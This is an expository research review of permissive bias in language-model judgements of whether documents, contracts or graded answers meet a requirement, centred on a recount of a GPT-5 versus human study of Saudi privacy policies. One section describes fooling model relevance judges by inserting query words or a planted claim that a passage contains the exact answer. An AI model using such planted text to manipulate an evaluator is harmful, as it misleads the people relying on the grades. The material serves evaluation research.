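# Permissive bias in language-model judgements of whether a text satisfies a requirement

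## What it takes for a text to state a requirement

Language models are increasingly used to decide whether a document contains what a rule requires, a job that auditors, lawyers and examiners have long done by hand. The rule may be a law, an accounting standard or a rubric (a written set of criteria for marking a piece of work), and whatever it demands of the text is the requirement. A model shows permissive bias when its mistakes systematically favour the text, for instance when it keeps answering yes for texts that lack the required statement. Models also make the opposite error, answering no when the statement is present, so any account of the bias has to count both.

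A small case shows where the trouble starts. Suppose an online shop publishes this privacy policy (shop and policy are both invented):

> We keep your name, address and order history for as long as we need them. You can access your personal data at any time by logging in to your account. You can ask us to delete your account. Customers in the European Union have additional rights.
>
> **Complaints**

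The policy ends there, with nothing under the last heading. A lenient reader would say it tells users they can request a copy of their data, because they can see what the shop holds on them and anyone who can see it can save it. A strict reader would disagree, because looking at data on a screen is different from asking for a copy and getting one, and no sentence in the policy says users can do that.

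Both readers understand the words correctly but differ over what counts as stating the requirement. A "strict reader" here is a person who answers yes only if the text itself states the required content, under a written definition of what counts. A declaration is a statement that meets the requirement as the rule defines it. The strict reader's answer depends heavily on the definition. If the law defined access as including a copy, the same reader would find a declaration in the policy's second sentence and answer yes.

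### The task

The model receives a document, a requirement (usually phrased as a question or a short claim) and a list of permitted answers. It returns one of the answers, often with a reason or a quotation. In *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) gave the task a form that later researchers reused. They collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and wrote 17 claims that a lawyer might want to check in any of them, such as that some obligations survive termination. For each contract and claim, a system must decide whether the contract supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it. If the contract supports or contradicts the claim, the system must also identify the sentences that show this.

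They left out claims about whether a clause is present, because earlier tools could already find the passage that deals with a topic. Judging what the passage states about the topic is a separate task. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap at PwC Germany, where software already matches each accounting requirement to passages in a company's report, but the auditor must still judge whether those passages satisfy it. In the invented policy, too, anyone can find the sentence about access, and the dispute is over what it states.

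### Four ways of falling short

The shop's policy fails different requirements in different ways. It doesn't mention how quickly the shop must answer a request. On copies, it grants only a related right, access. This is a near miss, meaning a text that uses the requirement's vocabulary or grants something similar without meeting it. On deletion, the right covers only some of the data, since a shop can close an account and keep the order history. The policy also mentions "additional rights", but it doesn't specify them and grants them only to some users. On complaints, it has a heading with no content. All four failures occur in real policies, including those that Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026), in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, checked against Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL).

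A strict reader can easily judge silence or an empty heading. Limited rights are harder to judge because the answer depends on how the rubric treats partial fulfilment, and published rubrics differ. The grading prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives no credit for partial fulfilment ("partial satisfaction is 0") and tells the model to judge meaning and evidence, "not keyword overlap". The default prompt of *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, allows a submission to satisfy a criterion implicitly, through context or tone. Both approaches are defensible for some purpose. A model that passes the access sentence under the *Autorubric* prompt has arguably followed its instructions, and in that case the permissiveness comes from the rubric.

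### Silence, denial and conduct

A policy can fail a requirement to tell users about their right to a copy of their personal data either by never mentioning copies or by stating "We do not provide copies of personal data." A yes/no question about whether the policy meets the requirement has the same answer in both cases. For a contract, the difference between silence and contradiction can decide a case. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clause that requires the recipient to promptly return all tangible information and confirm that it has destroyed the rest. This clause contradicts the claim that the recipient may keep some of the information, while a clause about disclosure to third parties neither supports nor contradicts it.

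Some answer sets distinguish a text that contradicts a requirement from one that leaves it undecided. In the contract task of *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-governed decisions, the model may answer "positive" only when the evidence supports every listed condition. It must answer "negative" when the evidence contradicts at least one condition, and "insufficient evidence" when some condition is undecided and none is contradicted. When Wang and colleagues gave five models their annotation guidelines as a prompt, between 4% and 11% of all answers treated a claim the text left undecided as contradicted. A yes/no question hides this mistake because the answer is no in both cases.

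A company's documents can also comply when its conduct does not, and vice versa. A shop can promise copies and ignore every request, or send copies to anyone who asks without announcing it. A verdict on the policy covers only what the shop has told its users. The gap between the document and the facts is wider when the document describes a product. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts and models to judge from excerpts of technical documentation whether AI systems comply with the European Union's AI Act. A real assessor may also look at source code or interview staff. Without that evidence, the verdict applies to the system as its maker describes it.

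### Entailment

The strict reader's test has a close relative in logic and linguistics, textual entailment: one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Wang and colleagues write it formally. For a text P and a claim H,

- P entails H if "P and not H" is unsatisfiable, meaning that no possible situation makes P true and H false;
- P contradicts H if "P and H" is unsatisfiable;
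- in every other case the label is neutral.

In the shop example, P is "You can access your personal data by logging in" and H is "You can request a copy of your personal data." P does not entail H, because a shop could display the data and turn down every request for a copy, which would make P true and H false. P may still make H likely, if most shops that display data would also send it on request, and this is why the lenient reader answers yes.

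A claim can be likely, or even true, without being entailed by a text. One example in Poliak (2020), *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, pairs the text "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany" with the claim that Becker is a Wimbledon champion. The claim is true, but the correct label is "not entailed" because a reader knows this from memory, not from the sentence. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) cautions that the probability that a claim follows from a text need not equal the probability that the claim is true. A model's stated confidence could refer to either probability.

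But the word "entailment" does not fix the standard by itself, because language researchers have often used it more loosely than logicians do. Poliak reprints the annotation rules of the first shared tests in the field, from the mid-2000s. Under those rules, annotators had to accept a claim that a human reader would infer to be "most likely true", assume common background knowledge, and count very probable inferences as yes. The lenient reading of the shop's policy is defensible by those rules, at least if the inference from access to copies is probable enough.

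To measure how much the choice of labelling standard matters, Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 contract examples from *ContractNLI* under guidelines that exclude "general plausibility or likely interpretation". Seventy-one claims changed from entailed to neutral, and 14 changed from neutral to entailed. The guidelines warn against habits such as assuming normal business practice and dropping restrictions. For example, a contract that lets a provider terminate does not thereby require advance notice, even if notice is usual. Similarly, permission to disclose information to affiliates is not general permission to disclose it.

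A strict standard has its own drawbacks, and it changes which cases are hard without eliminating them. The new labels leave open whether a confidentiality duty covering all information, "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", extends to spoken information, though most lawyers would readily infer that it does. The two annotators also agreed on only 81% of labels, and their disagreements clustered on the border between entailed and neutral.

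Entailment can also be too weak a test. One accounting rule requires a company to disclose the amount of receivables due in more than one year, and the company's report states that all receivables have a remaining maturity of less than one year. It follows that the amount is nil. Berger and colleagues used this pair as a worked example in several of their prompts. In some, the answer they supplied was that the company had disclosed the amount, and in one it was that the company had not. Both answers are possible until someone specifies whether a company may leave a disclosure for the reader to deduce.

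### Two directions of error

A model can make two kinds of error when compared with a reference reader, who is normally strict. A permissive error is a more favourable answer than the reader's, such as "yes" when the reader answers "no". A restrictive error is a less favourable answer, such as "no" when the reader answers "yes". If the options include a middle answer, such as "partly" or "other", choosing it is a permissive error when the reader answers "no" and a restrictive error when the reader answers "yes".

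The more common terms, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous in this field because "positive" can mean either that a text passes or that the checker has caught a violation. Berger and colleagues switch between the two meanings within a single paragraph. Rubrics complicate this further because some criteria describe faults, such as "the answer invents a source". A wrong yes on one of those is a restrictive error, since it counts against the text.

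In an invented example, a strict reader and a model both check 50 policies for a statement about copies. The strict reader finds that 20 meet the requirement and 30 fail it.

| | Policy meets the requirement | Policy fails the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 18 | 6 (permissive errors) |
| Model answers no | 2 (restrictive errors) | 24 |

The true positive rate, the share of texts meeting the requirement that the model marks as meeting it, is 18 / (18 + 2) = 90%. The true negative rate, the share of texts failing the requirement that the model marks as failing it, is 24 / (24 + 6) = 80%. Plain accuracy is 42 out of 50, or 84%. It would be the same if the model had wrongly passed two texts and wrongly failed six, instead of the reverse, so it doesn't show which error is more common. A model that passed every text would have a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative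 rate of zero. For this reason, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, average the two rates, which gives such a model 50%, no better than random guessing.

The rates are also more reliable than the raw counts. If the same model, with the same rates of 90% and 80%, judged 50 policies of which 40 meet the requirement, it would make four restrictive errors and two permissive ones. It would then look strict, although only the mix of policies had changed. Small counts can also be uneven by chance. If each of the eight errors in the table were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur about 29% of the time. Eight errors are therefore too few to establish permissive bias, which means a systematic excess of permissive errors.

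Models err in both directions. With the strict guidelines as their prompt, all five models that Wang and colleagues tested read neutral claims as entailed (12% to 30% of all answers) more often than entailed claims as neutral (1% to 10%). A written definition in the prompt therefore did not remove the permissive bias. When the same models first translated the contract into formal logic and then classified it, two of the five showed the opposite bias. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, read neutral claims as entailed in 3% of answers and entailed claims as neutral in 26%. When Alashwali and Alhuzali compared GPT-5 with human readers, GPT-5 was stricter than the humans twice as often as it was more lenient.

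### What a wrong answer costs

Such judgements are now used in privacy audits, to estimate how many websites inform users of their rights, and in checking financial reports against accounting standards. Their use is also spreading to the assessments that the AI Act requires before high-risk AI systems go to market. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and 7,500 euros per system, which explains the interest in automating these assessments. In all these uses, a wrong yes tends to stay hidden. Nobody rereads a document that has passed, users go without information they are legally entitled to, and the published compliance rate is too high unless someone corrects it for the model's error rates. A wrong no usually sends the document to a person, who loses some time correcting the mistake. Berger and colleagues, with their partners at PwC, concluded that a checking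 system should avoid wrongly passing a text "at all costs". Treating a wrong yes as the worse error makes sense only if a person reviews the rejections. If a regulator issued fines based on the model's judgement alone, a wrong no would mean fining a shop that had met every requirement.

Rubric grading of model outputs is probably the largest use by volume. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the grading model wrongly answers yes. A coding assistant has secret instructions not to reveal passwords or similar keys and not to mention the rule. When asked for a key, it refuses and cites the secret rule as its reason. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting its instructions, but the grading model answers yes because the assistant kept the key safe. It gives credit for a related good behaviour, much as the lenient reader credits access.

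When verdicts like this serve as rewards in training, a wrong yes rewards a model for a near miss, though the evidence suggests less cumulative damage than one might expect. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with rubric verdicts from a range of graders. Models trained with two cheap choices of grader ended on average only one to three points behind those trained with the best grader tested, although a very weak grader left the smallest model well below where it had started. The researchers compared each grader's verdicts with those of stronger models, using measures that distinguish wrong yeses from wrong noes, but did not trace which errors cause which training outcomes, so it remains unclear whether permissive errors do more harm in training than restrictive ones.

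## A comparison of GPT-5 and human readers on 91 Saudi privacy policies

Alashwali and Alhuzali mainly wanted to know how many online shops in Saudi Arabia follow the PDPL. They also put their questions to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, and compared its answers with their own. They recorded a cause for each of the 66 disagreements, which makes the study useful for understanding permissive errors, even though such errors were the minority.

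### The shops, the readers and the prompt

In June 2025, the researchers ran two Google searches from a device in Saudi Arabia, one with English shopping words and one with Arabic ones. They kept the 160 sites that worked, sold something, had a user login and operated in the country, then drew 100 of these at random. Nine had no privacy policy. Of the other 91 policies, 58 were in Arabic and 33 in English, with an average length of 1,943 words. Four were hardly privacy policies, containing placeholder text or unrelated content such as a returns policy.

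For each policy, the readers had to say whether it informs users about

- how long the shop keeps their personal data, or how it decides this (retention);
- the right to request the destruction of their personal data (deletion);
- their right to ask the shop for a copy of this data "in a readable and clear format" (copies);
- the mechanism for filing complaints and objections about data rights and processing (complaints).

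The permitted answers were "yes", "no" and "other". The human readers used "other" for edge cases, usually policies that granted only part of what the question asked for, such as access to data without a copy, or deletion of account data only. When they calculated how many shops comply, they counted "other" as a declaration, so a policy that only partly met a requirement could still pass.

Two researchers read the policies. For each question they searched the text for a list of likely words, skimmed the headings, chose an answer and pasted in the passage that supported it. They did nine sites together and the other 91 separately, in batches of about ten a day. After each batch they compared answers, discussed the differences and revised their definitions until they agreed on everything. (The 91 sites they read separately are not the same set as the 91 sites with policies. The numbers just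 happen to match.)

To show how far they agreed before these discussions, they report Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match, and p_e is the share that would match if each reader kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two researchers' kappa was 0.71 over all four questions, and ranged from 0.67 (copies) to 0.73 (complaints) on individual questions. So even experienced readers differed fairly often at first, and the answers later used as the reference came from negotiation.

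GPT-5 assessed the policies on 13 August 2025. A script converted each saved web page to plain text and sent it to the model with one question at a time, which produced 364 answers. The prompt instructed the model to act as a privacy compliance expert, use only the policy text, and give an answer, a reason, the relevant heading and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The prompt was in English even when the policy was in Arabic, and it contained no worked examples.

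The prompt given to GPT-5 also didn't define "other", and neither the instructions nor the questions mentioned the PDPL or Saudi Arabia. The human readers had both the definition and the legal context, having spent nearly two weeks agreeing on definitions under that law.

### How often they agreed

| Question | Same answer | Model more restrictive | Model more permissive | Human error | Model error |
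|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 87 of 91 (96%) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deletion | 84 of 91 (92%) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copies | 53 of 91 (58%) | 31 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Complaints | 74 of 91 (81%) | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 298 of 364 (82%) | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

For the overall agreement of 82%, kappa works out at 0.67. Alashwali and Alhuzali describe the four percentages as agreement after correcting errors, but they still count the human readers' four mistakes as disagreements. A separate table of performance scores in the paper corrects those mistakes. It shows agreement of 98% for retention and 95% for deletion, no change for the other two questions, and 83% overall, with a kappa of 0.69.

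GPT-5's overall kappa of 0.69 was close to the 0.71 between the two humans, but the figures differed more on individual questions. On retention, GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.96 with the final human answers, while the two humans had started at 0.71 with each other. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the humans had already discussed the final answers and then made corrections prompted by the model. On copies, the kappa was 0.31 for the model and 0.67 for the humans, so the problem there was specific to the model or to what it had been told.

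GPT-5's confidence scores averaged 0.87 on copies and 0.80 on complaints, although it agreed with the human readers much less often on copies.

### Why they disagreed

To find the causes, one researcher compared GPT-5's stated reason with the humans' reasoning and assigned a code, and the other reviewed the codes.

In four of the disagreements, GPT-5 was right and the human readers were wrong. GPT-5 gave the more favourable answer in three of these, where the humans had missed text. They had overlooked a retention statement in an introductory paragraph, and in another policy they had recorded only the first of a dozen retention statements, each in a different section. They had also missed a declaration in a policy that split its text among 26 fold-out menus, where the browser's search function could not find it. In the fourth case, GPT-5 was stricter. The policy let users have their details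 removed if they disagreed with changes to the policy, and the humans had read this as a general right to deletion.

The researchers recorded two disagreements as model errors, both about complaints. The script had sent GPT-5 the whole page, including the footer, and the model mistook general contact details there for a complaints mechanism. These errors are also permissive, but the researchers kept them separate because the model and the humans had read different text. They had fixed several similar mismatches before the run, such as a page that looked empty in the browser but had a policy hidden in its code.

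All 40 restrictive cases are labelled "literal interpretation". Of these, 31 come from the question about copies, which includes the phrase "in a readable and clear format". The PDPL uses this phrase, but hardly any of the shops do. Of the 50 policies that the humans counted as declaring the right, three used it and five had something equivalent. The humans deliberately ignored the omission and answered "yes" for any policy that promised a copy. GPT-5 interpreted the question literally and cited the policy's failure to specify the format.

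The seven restrictive cases on complaints involve softer wording. Some policies tell users they can write to an email address "if you have any concerns", and the humans accepted this as a complaints mechanism because the official PDPL guideline suggests similar language. GPT-5, which hadn't seen the guideline, answered that the policy described no mechanism. In the last two cases, a policy let users delete their account data, and the humans chose "other" while GPT-5 chose "no".

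For the 20 permissive cases the researchers found four causes.

- Misaligned contexts, 10 cases. A policy grants a right to "access" or "portability", and GPT-5 counts this as a right to a copy, as it would be under the GDPR but not under the PDPL.
- Generalization, 5 cases. A policy states how long the shop keeps one kind of data, user comments, and GPT-5 answers "yes" to the question about personal data in general.
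- Literal interpretation, 3 cases, all from one policy that consisted of headings with nothing under them. GPT-5 answered "other" on retention, deletion and copies because the headings contained the right words.
- Overanalysis, 2 cases. A policy mentions in one place that the shop uses personal data to respond to complaints, and gives general contact details in another. GPT-5 puts the two together and finds a complaints mechanism.

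### Recounting the disagreements

The published totals don't show how serious each disagreement was. Raising "other" to "yes" is a smaller mistake than finding a right in a policy that doesn't mention it. The table below separates these two kinds of mistake by combining the paper's counts of disagreements with its final counts of human answers. The table and the figures in the rest of this passage are recalculations that Alashwali and Alhuzali don't report, but the table does reproduce their overall agreement of 83% and kappa of 0.69.

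| Human answer | Model yes | Model other | Model no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 123 | 12 | 13 | 148 |
| Other | 13 | 3 | 15 | 31 |
| No | 4 | 5 | 176 | 185 |

In 13 of the 20 permissive cases, GPT-5 answered "yes" where the humans had answered "other". The study counts both answers as a declaration, so these differences don't change whether an item counts as declared. In the other seven, GPT-5 found something where the humans had found nothing, out of 185 such items (just under 4%). Three of the seven come from the policy with empty headings, and the other four come from four different policies. Adding the two footer errors brings the total to nine, or about 5%, and GPT-5 answered "yes" in only four of those nine.

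The humans chose "other" 31 times and GPT-5 chose it 20 times, but they chose it for the same item only three times. GPT-5 answered "yes" for six of the 19 policies that offer access without a copy, and "no" for the remaining 13. It also split the four policies that allow deletion of account data only, with two "yes" answers and two "no" answers. It therefore made permissive errors on some policies and restrictive errors on others with the same defect. GPT-5 may have been responding to real differences in the policies' wording, or it may have used "other" inconsistently because it wasn't told what that answer was for.

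This also weakens the published explanation of the restrictive cases on copies. According to the paper, the humans answered "yes" to policies that promised a copy, while GPT-5 answered more restrictively because the policies didn't state a format. That explanation fits 18 of the 31 cases. In the other 13, the humans answered "other" because the policy offered access only, and GPT-5 answered "no". A strict reader would also have answered "no", so these 13 count as restrictive errors only because the human readers gave partial credit.

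Even the 18 are debatable, because the phrase about format appears in both the question and the law, and a reader who held policies to the full wording would give the same answer as GPT-5. The humans had a good reason to be lenient, since a shop that promises a copy has told its customers most of what matters, but GPT-5 had no indication that they would be lenient.

Without the question about copies, there are 13 permissive cases and nine restrictive ones. If errors were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time, so it is not evidence of a lean in either direction. With "other" counted as a declaration, GPT-5's true positive rate over all four questions is 84% and its true negative rate is 95%, as expected of a strict judge. Without the question about copies, the rates are 93% and 94%, so they don't show a clear lean either.

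How to treat "other" matters as much as which questions to include. The next table counts the two footer errors as permissive and shows the effect of changing the human answer "other" to "no", as a reader who gives no credit for partial fulfilment would.

| Questions and treatment of the human "other" | Permissive errors | Restrictive errors |
|---|---|---|
| All four, "other" as a middle answer | 22 | 40 |
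| Without copies, "other" as a middle answer | 15 | 9 |
| All four, "other" counted as "no" | 25 | 25 |
| Without copies, "other" counted as "no" | 18 | 7 |

The same 364 GPT-5 answers look clearly strict in the top row and clearly permissive in the bottom one. The bottom row shouldn't be taken as the true result either, because twelve of its 18 permissive errors come from the complaints question, and six of those concern policies that grant a "right to object", which the humans treated as a partial answer. But the table does show that the main finding, that GPT-5 is too strict twice as often as it is too lenient, depends on fairly lenient human answers and on one phrase in one question.

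Most of GPT-5's errors have little effect on estimates of the share of shops that declare each item, because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled. Using the study's rule, the humans found declarations on retention in 42 policies, deletion in 51 and complaints in 36, while GPT-5's answers give 43, 50 and 35. The errors did not cancel for declarations on copies, which the humans found in 50 policies, compared with 32 based on GPT-5's answers.

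### One model, one run

Alashwali and Alhuzali tested one model in a single run, with one form of each question, which they consider acceptable for exploratory work. The study can't show whether the several models OpenAI has released since would make the same errors, or whether GPT-5 would repeat them if asked again. Earlier models let users lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer, but GPT-5 did not.

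A low temperature would not have guaranteed consistent answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models of the time 500 hard questions drawn from real court cases, with the temperature set to zero. The models still sometimes named a different party as the winner when given the same question again.

GPT-5's grading seems to vary a good deal. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had it mark the homework of 23 machine-learning students five times. Only 13% of the students received the same total every time, and one student's totals differed by as much as five points. GPT-4.1, at zero temperature, gave 65% of the students identical totals. Identical totals are a strict test of stability, since a change in any one mark changes the total.

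The closest parallel to the Saudi study is probably a screening task, in which a model decides whether a research abstract meets the criteria for a literature review. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice over 1,131 records with the same procedure. Both runs kept a similar number of records, but their decisions differed on 94 of the 1,131 (8%). If GPT-5 varied as much on privacy policies, about 30 of its 364 answers would change in a second run. The broad pattern on copies would very likely remain, since it rests on 31 cases with a common trigger, but the causes with two or three cases each might not appear again.

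### Causes assigned afterwards

The researchers re-examined their own answers only where GPT-5 had disagreed with them, so they did not check for mistakes that they and the model shared. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts generally advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The direct effect here was small, as four corrections moved overall agreement by about one percentage point. The number of shared mistakes remaining in the 302 matching answers is unknown. The humans missed things mostly in long or badly organised policies, and a model may miss some of the same things.

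The list of causes has a weaker basis than the counts. The researchers developed the codes while reading the disagreements, knowing which answers were theirs and which were the model's. The codes also rely on the reasons GPT-5 gave, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested such accounts from 18 models. They showed other models an answer, with or without its explanation, and asked them to predict what the first model would answer in a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. But depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. The tasks included predicting heart disease from a patient's profile, so the percentages may not carry over to legal texts. The results still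 suggest that GPT-5's stated reasons are worth reading, and that a few of the 60 cases coded as permissive or restrictive could have been assigned the wrong cause.

"Literal interpretation" is the least satisfactory of the labels because it doesn't predict whether a model will be too strict or too lenient on a new policy. It covers all 40 restrictive cases and three of the permissive ones. In the restrictive cases, the model required wording that the policy didn't contain, while in the policy with empty headings, it accepted the headings alone.

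One firmer test would be to ask about copies again without the phrase about format and see whether the answer changes. Alashwali and Alhuzali leave different question formats to future work. Without that test, the phrase very plausibly explains the 18 cases in which the humans answered "yes", but it is a doubtful explanation for the 13 policies that offered only access.

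## Matching keywords and headings instead of statements

GPT-5 answered "other" instead of "no" for the Saudi policy that had headings but no text. Alashwali and Alhuzali attribute this to keyword matching, because the headings and the questions share words.

On this explanation, the model finds words from the requirement, such as "copy" and "personal data", in the policy and correctly concludes that the policy deals with the topic. It then mistakenly answers as if the policy therefore stated what is required. A model that ignored the paragraph under a heading about copies would still often give the correct answer, because that paragraph usually grants the right to a copy.

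GPT-5's answer was also milder than a "yes". It chose "Other: please specify", which may have seemed the natural choice for a policy with relevant headings but no content. The study did not test the explanation, and three answers about a single policy could not have settled it. Researchers have run larger experiments on the simpler tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a passage answers a search query.

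### Sentences that share their words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known test of this shortcut, for models that judge entailment. Each item pairs a sentence with a claim that uses only words from that sentence. In some items the claim follows, as when "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor." In others it doesn't, as when "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors." A model that answers yes whenever the words match will be right on every item where the claim follows and wrong on all the rest.

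HANS covers three versions of the shortcut:

- lexical overlap, which accepts any claim built from the text's words;
- subsequence, which accepts any unbroken run of words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" yields "The actor danced";
- constituent, which accepts any complete clause, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" yields "The artist slept".

The constituent version matters most for legal texts because dropping an "if" turns a conditional right into a general one. The human readers of the Saudi policies made this mistake once, with a conditional right to deletion, but GPT-5 did not.

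For each version of the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all, and used them to test four models they had trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The best was BERT, a leading language model at the time.

| Version of the shortcut | BERT's accuracy when the claim follows | BERT's accuracy when it does not |
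|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

These are true positive rates close to 100% and true negative rates below 20%, an extreme permissive bias. The same model scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs, so its overall accuracy there did not reveal the bias. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, judging 75% correctly when the claim follows and 77% when it does not.

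The models probably learned the shortcut from their training data. Among the MNLI pairs in which the text contains all the claim's words, the claim follows from the text in 2,158 but doesn't in 261. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% in all six groups.

This fix could replace a permissive error with a restrictive one. In one experiment, the training data included passive sentences paired with claims that don't follow from them, but none paired with their active versions, which do follow. BERT then rejected every valid passive pair in the test, apparently because it had learned that passive sentences never entail anything.

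Old models still fail the test. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs whose claim does not follow averaged under 10% over three training runs, though it varied widely between runs. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although that answer is correct for only half of them.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports that larger models rely on the shortcut less. It measures reliance as accuracy on pairs that fit the shortcut minus accuracy on pairs that break it, so BERT's reliance on lexical overlap would be 95 − 16 = 79 points.

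*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on several kinds of shortcut. Across three prompting methods, its accuracy on individual test sets ranged from about 50% to 100%. Shortcuts still misled GPT-4 on some test sets, but its lowest accuracy was far above BERT's 4%. None of these results covers a leading model of 2026. A good HANS score from one would be hard to interpret because the test has been public since 2019 and could be in the model's training data.

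### Query words in search passages

Judging search results is closer to checking a policy, because the model has to decide whether a passage answers a question or merely shares its subject. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human judges on 4,222 passages. The possible scores were 0 (irrelevant), 1 (related, but does not answer the query), 2 (some answer) and 3 (the exact answer).

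The passages that models wrongly rated as relevant tended to contain the query's words. The passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of these words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. This difference alone doesn't prove that the model was matching words, because a passage that shares more words with a query is usually closer to its subject and harder to judge.

The researchers therefore strung together 100 random words for each query and inserted the query at a random point, either whole or one word at a time. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top rating to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. It did so less often with two longer prompts, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, was largely unaffected by the inserted queries.

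The study also inserted queries into real passages that both the human judge and the model had rejected. Errors were more frequent in this test but milder, mostly ratings of 1. The study counts any rating above 0 as an error, which is debatable because a sensible passage with the query in the middle is arguably "related" without answering it. The same argument can't justify rating nonsense a 3. GPT-5's "other" for the empty headings gave partial credit, much like a rating of 1.

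In another test, each passage began with the bare assertion "The passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer." The equivalent in a privacy policy would be a statement that the policy complies with the law. Most models were less affected by this than by planted query words. All the larger ones except Cohere's Command-R+ rated every nonsense passage 0, and they made few errors on real passages. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) later reused the judging prompt in its insertion experiments and found that arbitrary inserted content can deceive language-model judges.

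A model can be sensitive to keywords without having a permissive bias. Alaofi and colleagues published precision figures from which both kinds of error on the ordinary passages can be calculated, if ratings of 2 and 3 count as relevant.

| Model and prompt | Permissive errors | Restrictive errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 23% of passages | 4% |
| GPT-4, prompt asking for an explanation | 10% | 12% |
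| GPT-4o, simplest prompt | 10% | 11% |

GPT-4 was heavily biased towards "relevant" with one prompt but not with the other. GPT-4o showed no overall bias, but the passages it wrongly accepted tended to share the query's vocabulary, containing 81% of its words, the highest share for any of the nine models. Its errors balanced out because it also wrongly rejected other passages.

### Mentioning a rubric's terms

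In the same way, an answer graded against a rubric can name the concepts in a criterion without explaining or applying them. Several grading systems from 2026 include instructions against this. The grading prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) separates "superficial mention" from adequate treatment and gives no credit for headings alone, so a grader that followed it would fail the headings-only policy. Under a revised criterion in *PReMISE* (2026), repeating the prompt's jargon without showing understanding does not count. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the problem earlier, when the rubric is written, by prompting the model for criteria that are "hard to satisfy through verbosity, boilerplate, or keyword stuffing".

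Other designers worry more about graders that insist on exact words. The prompt in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) forbids literal string matching. If a rubric asks for a PhD focused on British and American naval history and the answer mentions only a PhD in history, the grader should give partial credit. *QUBRIC* (2026) addresses both mistakes by having its grader accept a concept in any wording but give no credit if the grader would have to fill gaps in the answer. The prompt that Peng and colleagues use for research reports also allows different phrasing, and its example of a "no" is a response that mentions a related concept without addressing the criterion.

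These instructions show which errors their writers expected, but not how often graders make those errors or how well the instructions prevent them.

### Word matching or a reasonable guess

Besides keyword matching, a guess about missing text could explain GPT-5's answers about the empty headings. A person who saw the heading "Requesting a copy of your data" might guess that the shop grants this right and that the text below had gone missing. Text could have gone missing in the Saudi study, where the extraction script could not read policies in pop-up windows or PDF files until the researchers fixed them by hand. The guess would be a plausible conclusion from someone who understood the heading, but it would still be an error by the strict standard and would break the prompt's instruction to use only the policy text. Guessing might need a different remedy from keyword matching, because a note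 that the page is complete should stop a reader from guessing but would not affect a word matcher.

To find out whether a model responds to words or to statements, a researcher has to vary them separately. For the right to a copy, the test sentences might look like this (all four are invented):

| | States the right | Does not state the right |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the requirement's words | You can request a copy of your personal data. | Many laws contain the words "copy", "request" and "personal data". |
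| Avoids those words | Write to us and we will send you everything we have on file about you. | We deliver within three working days. |

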